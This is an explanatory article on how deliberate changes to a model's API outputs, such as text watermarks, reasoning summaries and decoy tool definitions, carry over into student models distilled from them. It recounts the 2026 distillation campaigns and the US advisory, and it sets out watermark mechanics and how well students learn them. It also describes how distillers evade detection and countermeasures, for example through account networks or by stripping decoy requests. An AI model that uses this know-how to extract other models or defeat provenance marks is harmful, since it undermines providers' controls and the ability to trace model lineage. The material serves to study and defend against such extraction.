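# How deliberate changes to a model's outputs carry over into models distilled from them

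## What is distillation through an API, and why would a change in the outputs reach the student?

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly reach the public through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive text. A customer can collect thousands of a teacher's answers this way and train a student on them without seeing the teacher's internal workings. The company that serves the teacher is the provider, and the party that trains the student is the distiller.

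Much distillation is ordinary engineering, in which developers compress their own large models into small ones that cost less to run or fit on a phone. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates this authorised kind, which happens inside a company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation. In adversarial distillation, the distiller typically has only the teacher's outputs and often breaks the provider's terms of use by training on them. Several providers have reported large adversarial campaigns.

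The provider, though, can alter the text before anyone collects it. Can it later detect that a student was trained on the altered text? And what does the student learn besides the skills the distiller wanted, including behaviour that nobody meant to pass on?

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

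probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%, which make up the next-token distribution. The software then draws one word at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next word.

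Most systems also have a setting called temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, and 0.1 raises it to 95%, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. Always choosing the most likely word is called greedy decoding, and it tends to produce generic and repetitive text.

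A provider can intervene in this loop by adding values to the logits, replacing the source of randomness used to sample each token, or rewriting the text after the model finishes. In each case, the customer sees only the final text.

### Fitting a student to collected answers

The term distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), where the student had access to the teacher's full probabilities. These carry much more information than a label alone. In an illustration from *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher looks at a picture of a cat and gives 72% to cat, 20% to fox, 6% to dog and 2% to rabbit. The student can learn from these probabilities that this cat looks rather like a fox.

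Commercial APIs seldom offer that much. Token probabilities were once widely available, but many providers have since restricted them because they make extraction easier (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). The distiller then has only sampled text to work with. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) had already described how to distill from text alone in machine translation. The teacher generates sentences from a set of inputs, and the student is trained on them as if they were ordinary training data.

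Distillers of large language models mostly do the same thing now, by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here pairs of prompts and teacher answers. Training adjusts the student's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce a loss, which *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) writes out in a form equivalent to this:

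loss = − sum, over every token in every answer, of log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

P is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher produced. The loss treats every token the same way, so the student lowers it by better predicting either a word that carries the answer or a word that is just the teacher's usual choice.

Suppose a teacher writing weather reports has to choose between two adjectives, and picks "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%. The student starts out picking "overcast" 30% of the time. Each "overcast" in the training text raises the student's logit for that word in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and each "grey" lowers it in proportion to 0.3. Over ten reports, six increases of 0.7 and four decreases of 0.3 give a net increase of 3.0, so the student picks "overcast" more often. When its rate reaches 60%, the increases are 0.4 each and the decreases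 are 0.6 each. Both total 2.4, so the rate stops rising. A student that wrote "overcast" every time would do worse, because its loss on each "grey" would be enormous. More generally, Hinton and colleagues show that at a temperature of 1, the gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's.

Samples can therefore be used in place of the hidden probabilities. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* makes the general point that sampled sequences give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on them has the same target as training on the probabilities.

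The balance also holds whatever the reason for the teacher's rate. If the provider raises "overcast" to 70%, training moves the student toward 70%. If the provider instead serves the model at a temperature of 0.5, the original 60:40 split becomes about 69:31, and training moves the student toward 69%. The student is trained only on the text as served and has no access to what the teacher would otherwise have written.

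In practice, the student moves toward the 60% rate but may not reach it. If the training text contains only 100 relevant sentences, the share that use "overcast" can easily be 55% or 65% by chance. With 10,000 sentences, the share will nearly always be within a percentage point of 60%. Real passages also rarely repeat word for word, so the student has to generalise from similar ones, and how well it does so depends on its size and how long it trains.

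Whether a change in the outputs reaches the student may also depend on the method of fine-tuning. Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many distillers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, *LoFT*). For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 16 trains two small matrices totalling about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original. Whether LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning depends on the task. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing research from Thinking Machines, reports that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. In the *On-Policy Distillation* experiments, however, a LoRA student trailed a fully fine-tuned one by 13% on a mathematics test after training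 on a large set of teacher answers. Many of the academic experiments on altered outputs use LoRA students, so their results may not apply exactly to a distiller who updates every weight.

### Habits that travel with the content

Experiments on real models support the arithmetic. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its accuracy was still 88.9% when the words in each answer were shuffled, so much of what distinguishes the chatbots is their choice of words.

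They then looked at what distillation does to such signatures. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two different base models, from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. In the other, they fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. The second result is the cleaner evidence because the copies started out identical and the prompts were the same, so only the teacher's text differed.

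Students also pick up their teacher's grammatical habits. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, on the outputs of five teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher from the student's writing. Measuring the similarity of the texts barely helped. Sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner–adjective–noun–preposition, worked much better, identifying the right teacher between 50% and 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that this is well short of proof about any particular student.

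A student can pick up habits in how the teacher acts, as well as in its wording. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as a coding agent, with a student fine-tuned on records of that work. The student took over all of the teacher's types of action, such as opening files and running tests, and its choices among them were more concentrated. The paper also suggests that copying the teacher's procedure helps the student succeed, but the evidence is weak, because successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns and failed runs shared 19.3%.

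Distillers usually follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model writes its own attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that earned a high reward, for instance by reaching the correct answer. Thinking Machines compares this to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is the result of each game, and compares learning from a teacher's text to watching a grandmaster's moves. Since reinforcement learning rewards results and supplies no text to copy, it might gradually remove habits that serve no purpose.

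So far, further training after distillation seems to leave the teacher's traces detectable. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Ten of them had gone through further reward-based or self-play training with no new R1 text. Using only the models' current outputs, a method based on grammatical patterns picked R1 from a pool of candidate teachers for all twelve, on each of four sets of test prompts. It also correctly ruled out R1 for the two base models from before distillation. An earlier method by Wadhwa and colleagues identified R1 for nine of the twelve on mathematics prompts but only one on conversational prompts, so a weaker test can miss a trace that survives. All twelve models share a single teacher, which limits how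 far the result generalizes.

In another form of distillation, the student copies much less. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines black-box on-policy distillation as training in which the student writes its own answers and receives feedback derived from the teacher's text. The Frontier Model Forum likewise lists distillers who use the teacher as a grader or critic. A quirk in the teacher's choice of adjectives has a far less direct route into such a student. The experiments above all start from fine-tuning on teacher text, so they give little idea how much of the quirk would carry over.

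### Why providers change their outputs

An output perturbation is any deliberate change a provider makes to what its model would otherwise return. Providers have four main reasons to make one.

| Purpose | What the provider does | What may reach the student |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Puts a secret statistical pattern in the word choice (a watermark) or plants some other fingerprint | A faint habit that the provider can test for |
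| Degrade | Disturbs the choice of words or corrupts some answers | Weaker skills, or the errors themselves |
| Withhold | Refuses, or shortens and summarises the reasoning | Less to learn from, and perhaps a habit of refusing or of skipping steps |
| Comply with law | Marks text as machine-made so that others can recognise it | A trace much like a watermark's, as a side effect |

Other writers classify these changes differently. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) sorts defences by mechanism into perturbation (paraphrasing), poisoning (substituting wrong answers) and throttling (which includes removing reasoning and cutting off responses). This scheme leaves out watermarks and marks required by law. Libon and colleagues object to classifying changes by their purpose at all, because they think what matters is the effect on the distiller. Their example of summarised reasoning is a good one, since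 providers use it both to make responses faster and to keep the full reasoning from distillers.

What counts as success still depends on the purpose of the change. An identifying mark works only if the student picks it up, ideally with no harm to its abilities. A degrading change works if the student gets worse while paying customers notice nothing. Withholding works if the student fails to learn some skill. The student learns from the outputs in the same way whatever their purpose, so a provider that shortens its model's reasoning to protect a skill may also teach the student to be brief.

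### What counts as evidence of training

A provider that wants to identify students can't rely on resemblance alone, because models can easily resemble each other for other reasons. A student that writes "overcast" 60% of the time may have learned it from newspapers. Sun and colleagues used a classifier to attribute answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot, to one of five other models, and it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. That could reflect training on ChatGPT's outputs, ChatGPT text on the web, or similar data and methods.

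A p-value here is the probability of a test result at least as strong as the one observed if the student had never trained on the marked outputs. If a provider's secret rule favours one of two equally good words in each of 100 test sentences, and a student that never trained on the marked outputs would match the rule half the time, that student has about a 2.8% chance of matching it 60 or more times. Over 1,000 independent sentences, the chance of matching at least 60% of the time is less than one in a billion, so a preference too slight to notice in any single answer can still be strong evidence across many answers.

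A false positive occurs when a test flags an innocent student, meaning one that did not train on the provider's outputs. A provider that flags every model with a p-value below 1% and tests 500 innocent ones should expect to flag about five of them. The probability that a flagged student trained on the outputs also depends on how many of the tested models did, so a p-value of 1% does not make that probability 99%. The p-value is also accurate only if the provider correctly assumes how often innocent students match the rule. If they match it 55% of the time for some unrelated reason, rather than 50%, the chance of 60 or more matches in 100 rises from about 3% to roughly 18%.

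## What do providers do to their outputs today?

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting answers from its model Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Of these exchanges, more than 13 million came from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got around this by using resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

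The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that in ordinary use, so counting each account's requests could easily miss the activity. Anthropic instead looked for shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and the same narrow kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

Anthropic then traced the campaigns to particular companies through network (IP) addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Metadata from one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of another matched MiniMax's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. All of this is evidence about who collected the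 text. Anthropic does not report testing any of the three companies' models for traces of Claude, so the case does not show whether such a test would work. It also does not establish how much of the collected text was used to train any finished model.

The campaigns also differed in what they collected. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted examples of Claude coding and using software tools as an agent. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. In that use, the student never copies Claude's prose.

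Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had reported similar activity eleven days earlier, describing frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy Gemini, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Libon and colleagues recount OpenAI's own accusation against DeepSeek, which OpenAI says used third-party routing services to hide where its queries came from. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation, in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

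### The September advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the accusation in much more detail. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction.

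The agencies write in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had published R1. The dates or the list of models must be wrong, which is a reason for caution about the advisory's claims about specific models.

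The agencies make three main recommendations. Two are conventional: providers should watch for suspicious accounts and share information with each other. The third is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the collected text is less useful. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes include less depth of reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. None of these requires a wrong answer. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew about the change could work around it. They say distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. However, safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told when a provider changes what they receive.

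Ordinary customers have a large stake in how sure a provider should be of an attack before it alters its answers. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the advice as applying to requests that a provider judges malicious with high confidence. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large business customers can produce some of the same signals as a distiller. If the threshold were low, some of them would unknowingly pay for deliberately weakened answers.

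China rejected the accusations the next day. The Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said US companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning separately credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

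The Commerce Ministry had made the same two arguments together in July, after US accusations over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the July reply as flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. The two sides largely agree that distillation itself is legitimate. They disagree partly about the facts, although the September reply does not address individual findings, and partly about the terms of use. The US agencies treat breaching those terms as part of the offence, whereas the ministry considers some of them, such as broad geographic restrictions, unfair.

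### Which measures are known

Public evidence for these measures varies. Providers have published technical explanations of some, while others are known only from leaked code or a single sentence in a company report.

| Measure | Evidence that it is in use | Is distillation the stated purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in Claude's text | Anthropic confirms it and lists the models | No, the purpose is to comply with EU law |
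| Watermark in Gemini's text | Google DeepMind tested it on live traffic; how much text carries it now is less clear | No, the purpose is to identify AI-written text |
| Summaries in place of full reasoning | Google confirms it; researchers report the same of OpenAI and Anthropic | In part |
| False tool definitions in Claude Code | Leaked source code | Yes, according to names in the code |
| Summaries of what Claude Code writes between actions | Leaked source code, which limits it to Anthropic staff | Yes, according to names in the code |
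| Defences that make students perform worse | Google says it has them but does not describe them | Yes |
| Subtly altered answers for suspected distillers | US agencies recommend it | Yes |

### Watermarks and the EU's marking rules

The best-documented measure is the text watermark that Anthropic announced in August 2026 for new Claude models. The EU's AI Act has required providers in its market to mark AI-generated content since 2 August of that year, and Anthropic and about 190 other organisations signed a code of practice on how to do so. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) identifies the method as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which uses a secret key to choose between words that would suit the sentence about equally well. The announcement gives EU compliance as the reason for the watermark and does not mention distillation.

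Text that distillers collect from Claude also contains the watermark. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region, including in text from the chat app, the API and cloud resellers such as AWS. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that customers cannot turn it off. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released well before the law applied.

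For six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes the temperature or either of two settings that restrict the model to its most likely tokens. A distiller might well change these settings, for instance to collect several different answers to the same question. The text that companies collected in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February has no watermark, because it predates the watermark.

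The watermark can only be added where there is a choice between acceptable words, but code, which MiniMax and Moonshot wanted most, often has only one correct continuation. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, although comments leave more room for it. A student model trained mainly on Claude's code would therefore get less of the watermark per token than one trained on its essays.

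Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains information about a user, organisation or conversation. Even a perfect trace of the watermark in a student model could therefore identify only Claude as the source, and Anthropic would still need account records to work out who had collected the text. Outsiders have limited means of checking for the watermark because Anthropic's detector is in private preview for eligible groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and for some businesses.

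Google has an older watermark, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. According to Anthropic's account of that paper, Google DeepMind had served watermarked answers to part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, a joint announcement with Google DeepMind, presents the method as a way to tell whether a model wrote a text, which could help with misinformation and misattribution. The live test shows that Gemini has served watermarked text to the public, but not how much of the Gemini API's output, which a distiller would mostly collect, is watermarked today.

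A company that has signed the EU code may not yet watermark its text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to make their older models comply. Anthropic expects other large developers to introduce their own watermarks, each with a different key and perhaps a different method, so a student trained on several teachers could have both marked and unmarked text in its data.

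### Summaries in place of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This reasoning trace is useful to a distiller because it shows how the model solved the problem, and several providers no longer provide it in full. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Gemini's traces are typically summarised before users see them. Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI shows only model-written summaries for its o-series reasoning models, and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4.

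Google's summaries are partly meant for speed, but Google also discusses them in connection with distillation. In the campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, the distillers told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the main language of the user's question. Google concluded from the range of questions that they wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the internal traces, but it does not say how many of the prompts, if any, had already succeeded.

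DeepSeek asked Claude to explain completed answers, which was another way to obtain reasoning for training. An explanation written afterward may not match the reasoning that produced the answer, but a student model can train on it in the same way. Anthropic says Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces later in its campaign.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a coding assistant that runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to Claude. The leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that internal code had leaked and blamed human error in packaging the release. Alex Kim, an independent developer who examined the code the same day, describes two features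 intended to hinder distillation (Kim, 2026).

The first involves fake tools. Claude Code works by calling tools, such as one that opens a file. The system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation, defines the tools available to Claude. When the feature is on, Anthropic's server silently adds definitions of tools that do not exist. According to Kim, these decoys pollute the data of anyone who records the traffic to train a competing model. A student model trained on such records might learn to call tools it will never have, though Kim does not report an experiment testing this.

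Anthropic can turn the feature on or off remotely, and it works only when Anthropic's command-line program connects directly to Anthropic's service. A distiller could avoid it by reaching Claude another way or by removing the request for decoys from the traffic before it reaches the server. Kim thinks anyone serious about distillation would find a workaround after about an hour with the code.

The second feature replaces the text Claude writes between tool calls, where it often explains what it has found and what it plans to do next, with a summary. The server returns the summary with a cryptographic signature, which it can use to restore the original on a later turn. Claude can then continue from the full text, while anyone recording the traffic gets only the summaries. According to Kim, the leaked version restricted this feature to Anthropic's employees.

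The code's labels leave little doubt about the purpose of either feature, but they don't show whether any customer ever received altered output. Anthropic's comments to Nolan addressed the leak but not the features, and the company did not respond to a request for comment for Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, which drew on Kim's analysis. Libon and colleagues cite Kim when they list both features among defences that providers have deployed, but the code alone cannot establish that. A remote switch may have been off, and a feature limited to employees offers no protection against outside distillers.

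### Statements about degrading students

Google has come closest to saying publicly that it tries to make its outputs less useful for distillation. In its February report, it mentions "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance", but it gives no method or measurements. The defences might alter the text, shorten it or cut off a suspicious account before it has collected enough outputs to train a student. Only the first two would count as output perturbations.

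Anthropic was more tentative that month, saying it was developing safeguards in its products, API and models to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. It said this before both the leak and the advisory, and in that statement it did not say whether the planned safeguards included the false tools.

The advisory's proposal is still only a recommendation, and because it requires secrecy, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a provider has adopted it. A customer who gets a shorter explanation one day, or a different route to the same answer, usually can't tell a deliberate change from random sampling. Comparing many answers to the same prompts from a suspected account and an unsuspected one could reveal a consistent difference, but distillers with thousands of accounts are better placed to do this than most paying customers.

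## How does a watermark in the text become a habit of the student?

A text watermark changes how software draws the next token from the model's probabilities. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the 2024 *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text, divides such schemes into three parts. A seed generator turns a secret key, and usually the last few tokens, into a number. A sampling rule uses that number to choose the next token. A scoring function later measures how closely the choices in a text match the key. The student never receives the key, so it can learn about the watermark only from the teacher's text.

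### The green list

The green-list watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, works by changing the logits. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It takes the last few tokens of the text. The number of tokens it takes is the window.
2. It runs them and the key through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
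3. It uses the number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for instance half and half.
4. It adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token, then applies softmax and samples as usual.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. With lists of equal size, about 100 of every 200 tokens in ordinary text should be green. The chance of finding 130 or more without the watermark is well under one in 10,000.

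Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's odds against the red tokens by e to the power δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If a green token has probability p and all its rivals are red, its new probability is:

7.4p ÷ (7.4p + 1 − p)

The watermark raises the probability of a green token that starts at 50% to about 88%, but one that starts at 1% rises only to about 7%. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", an example Anthropic uses, the model might give "Mathematica" a probability of 99.99%. Even if "Mathematica" is red and every alternative is green, the watermark lowers that probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

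The watermark therefore has most of its effect where several words are plausible. Entropy, the sum of −p × ln p over all the candidate words, measures how evenly the probability is spread among them. A choice between two words at 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, a choice at 99% and 1% has 0.06, and a certain choice has zero.

### Replacing the dice

The green list distorts the teacher's word choice, and a larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but the text worse. A distortion-free watermark avoids this by leaving the probabilities alone and replacing the random number used to pick each token with one determined by a key. Averaged over all possible keys, every token has exactly the probability the model assigned it.

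The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the best-known version, often called Gumbel-max, in 2022. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and r = 0.5, while "grey" has 40% and r = 0.7. The values are 0.31 for "overcast" and 0.41 for "grey", so the software picks "grey". A synonym with a probability of 1% would need an r above 0.99 to be picked.

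But a provider normally uses one key for a long time rather than averaging over many, and with one key the same preceding tokens always produce the same values of r. Here, "grey" wins whenever those tokens come up and the probabilities are near 60:40. If the rest of the sentence makes "overcast" 90% likely, though, the scores become 0.46 for "overcast" and 0.03 for "grey", and "overcast" wins.

To detect the watermark, the software adds up −ln(1 − r) for the tokens in a text. In unmarked text, the total averages 1 per token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that the expected total for marked text is higher by at least 0.64 times the text's entropy.

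With Gumbel-max, the same prompt always gives the same answer, and the text can get stuck in a loop when a phrase repeats. In an experiment by Sander and colleagues, 39.8% of a teacher's mathematics solutions passed a quality filter under Gumbel-max, compared with 48.0% without a watermark. Their scheme, TextSeal, switches at random between two keys to restore some variety, and 47.0% of the teacher's solutions passed with it.

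SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, uses a tournament instead. For each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary. The software draws candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. The software then pairs the winners and compares them using the next round's scores, until one candidate remains. Sander and colleagues tested tournaments of ten rounds, which start with 1,024 candidates.

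A single round is enough to show why this is distortion-free. Take the same 60:40 choice and draw two candidates:

- If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast". Its chance rises from 40% to 64%.
- If the scores are the other way round, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", which happens 16% of the time.
- If both words score 0, or both score 1, "grey" stays at 40%.

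The four combinations of scores are equally likely across keys, so the chance of "grey" averages 40% (the mean of 64%, 16%, 40% and 40%). With a fixed key, however, only one combination applies after a given run of tokens. If "grey" scores 1 against 0 in a second round as well, its chance rises to 87%.

### Why training picks up the pattern

Fine-tuning moves the student toward the word rates in the text the distiller collected, as in the earlier weather example. Suppose a green-list watermark with δ = 2 makes "overcast" green and "grey" red after "cold and". The teacher's rate for "overcast" rises from 60% to 92%, and training moves the student toward that higher rate. After "damp and", "overcast" might be red and "grey" green, so the rate falls to 17%. The average across the two contexts is 54%, close to the original 60%. So the student can acquire a strong habit after each phrase while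 barely changing how often it uses the word overall.

The green list depends only on the window of preceding tokens, so the same list recurs across unrelated texts. If the window is a single token, the same green list applies after every "and". The texts may be about weather, tax or football, and their content affects the student's predictions in different ways, but the watermark favours the same words each time, so its effects accumulate into a habit. Researchers call watermarked text radioactive when a model trained on it shows a detectable trace of the watermark.

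Longer windows are much harder to learn. The hash makes each list look unrelated to the others, so the student has to learn each one separately. Knowing the list that follows "cold and" does not help it predict the one that follows "damp and". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible windows of one token, 2.5 billion of two and 125 trillion of three. Most of the longer windows never occur in real text, but enough do that the student sees far fewer examples of each.

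In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a student model, Llama-7B, on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a watermarked teacher, then had it continue passages from web pages. The student favoured the watermarked tokens most after runs of tokens that were common in its training data. After runs that made up less than about one in 20,000 of all runs in that data, its choices were close to those in unmarked text.

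The table gives their median p-values for one million tokens of the student's writing. A smaller value is stronger evidence of the watermark.

| Preceding tokens in the window | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed rule everywhere) | 6 × 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰²⁸ |
| One | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
| Two | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Some teachers also repeat themselves more than others, which gives their students more practice with each window. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) compared students of several teachers whose outputs were watermarked using TextSeal with a three-token window. Students of gpt-oss-120B repeated 65.3% of their two-word contexts, and a test that counts favoured tokens in the student's writing flagged 18% of these students. Students of Llama-3.1-8B repeated 92.1%, and the test flagged 93% of them. The teachers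 differed in other ways, but neither the length of their answers nor their students' gains in accuracy tracked the detection rate in the same way.

### The first systematic test

Companies considered marking their outputs to catch copied models before chatbots became common. Early schemes for translation and other text APIs replaced certain words with synonyms, so that a copied model would show the same unusual word choices. CATER, from 2022, made the choice of synonym depend on the grammar around the word. This kept overall word frequencies close to normal and made the rule harder for a distiller to spot.

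Those schemes were built for a copied model to learn, but green lists and distortion-free watermarks were designed to identify text, and it was unclear whether a student would learn them. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test. It covered a green list with a one-token window, Aaronson's scheme with windows of two to four tokens, and a related scheme that takes its random numbers from a token's position in the text instead of from the preceding tokens.

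They also compared two ways of training the student. In one, a small model, Pythia 1.4B, was fine-tuned on 640,000 watermarked passages from Llama 2 7B, as a distiller using an API would do it. In the other, a copy of Llama 2 7B was trained to match the teacher's full next-token distribution after the watermark had been applied. An API distiller can rarely use this second method, which also requires the two models to share a vocabulary. The table shows the median p-value for a 200-token passage from each student.

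| Watermark | Trained on samples | Matched to distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson's scheme, two-token window | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Aaronson's scheme, three-token window | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| Aaronson's scheme, four-token window | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Position-based, one starting point | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Position-based, 256 starting points | 0.002 | 0.046 |

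The position-based test cannot return a value below 0.0001, so its strongest results may understate the evidence. The student trained on the teacher's full distributions showed the stronger trace of the green-list watermark, while the student trained on samples showed the stronger trace of Aaronson's. The two students were different models, so the Aaronson result doesn't establish that samples are better for passing on a watermark. It does show that a student can pick one up without access to the teacher's probabilities.

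The four-token result is weak but not zero. The student trained on samples had a median of 0.30, compared with about 0.5 for a model with no trace. Pooling many such passages could give strong evidence if they don't keep repeating the same phrases.

Students also needed more training data to learn watermarks that disturb the text less. When Gu and colleagues trained the distribution-matching student five times longer on more text, its median p-value for the three-token version of Aaronson's scheme fell from 0.11 to 0.00014. In students trained on samples, the trace was still getting stronger at 640,000 passages.

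The students also picked up a side effect. Aaronson's scheme makes text repetitive when the window is short, and the student that matched the two-token version repeated 12% of its three-token sequences, compared with 3% for the original model.

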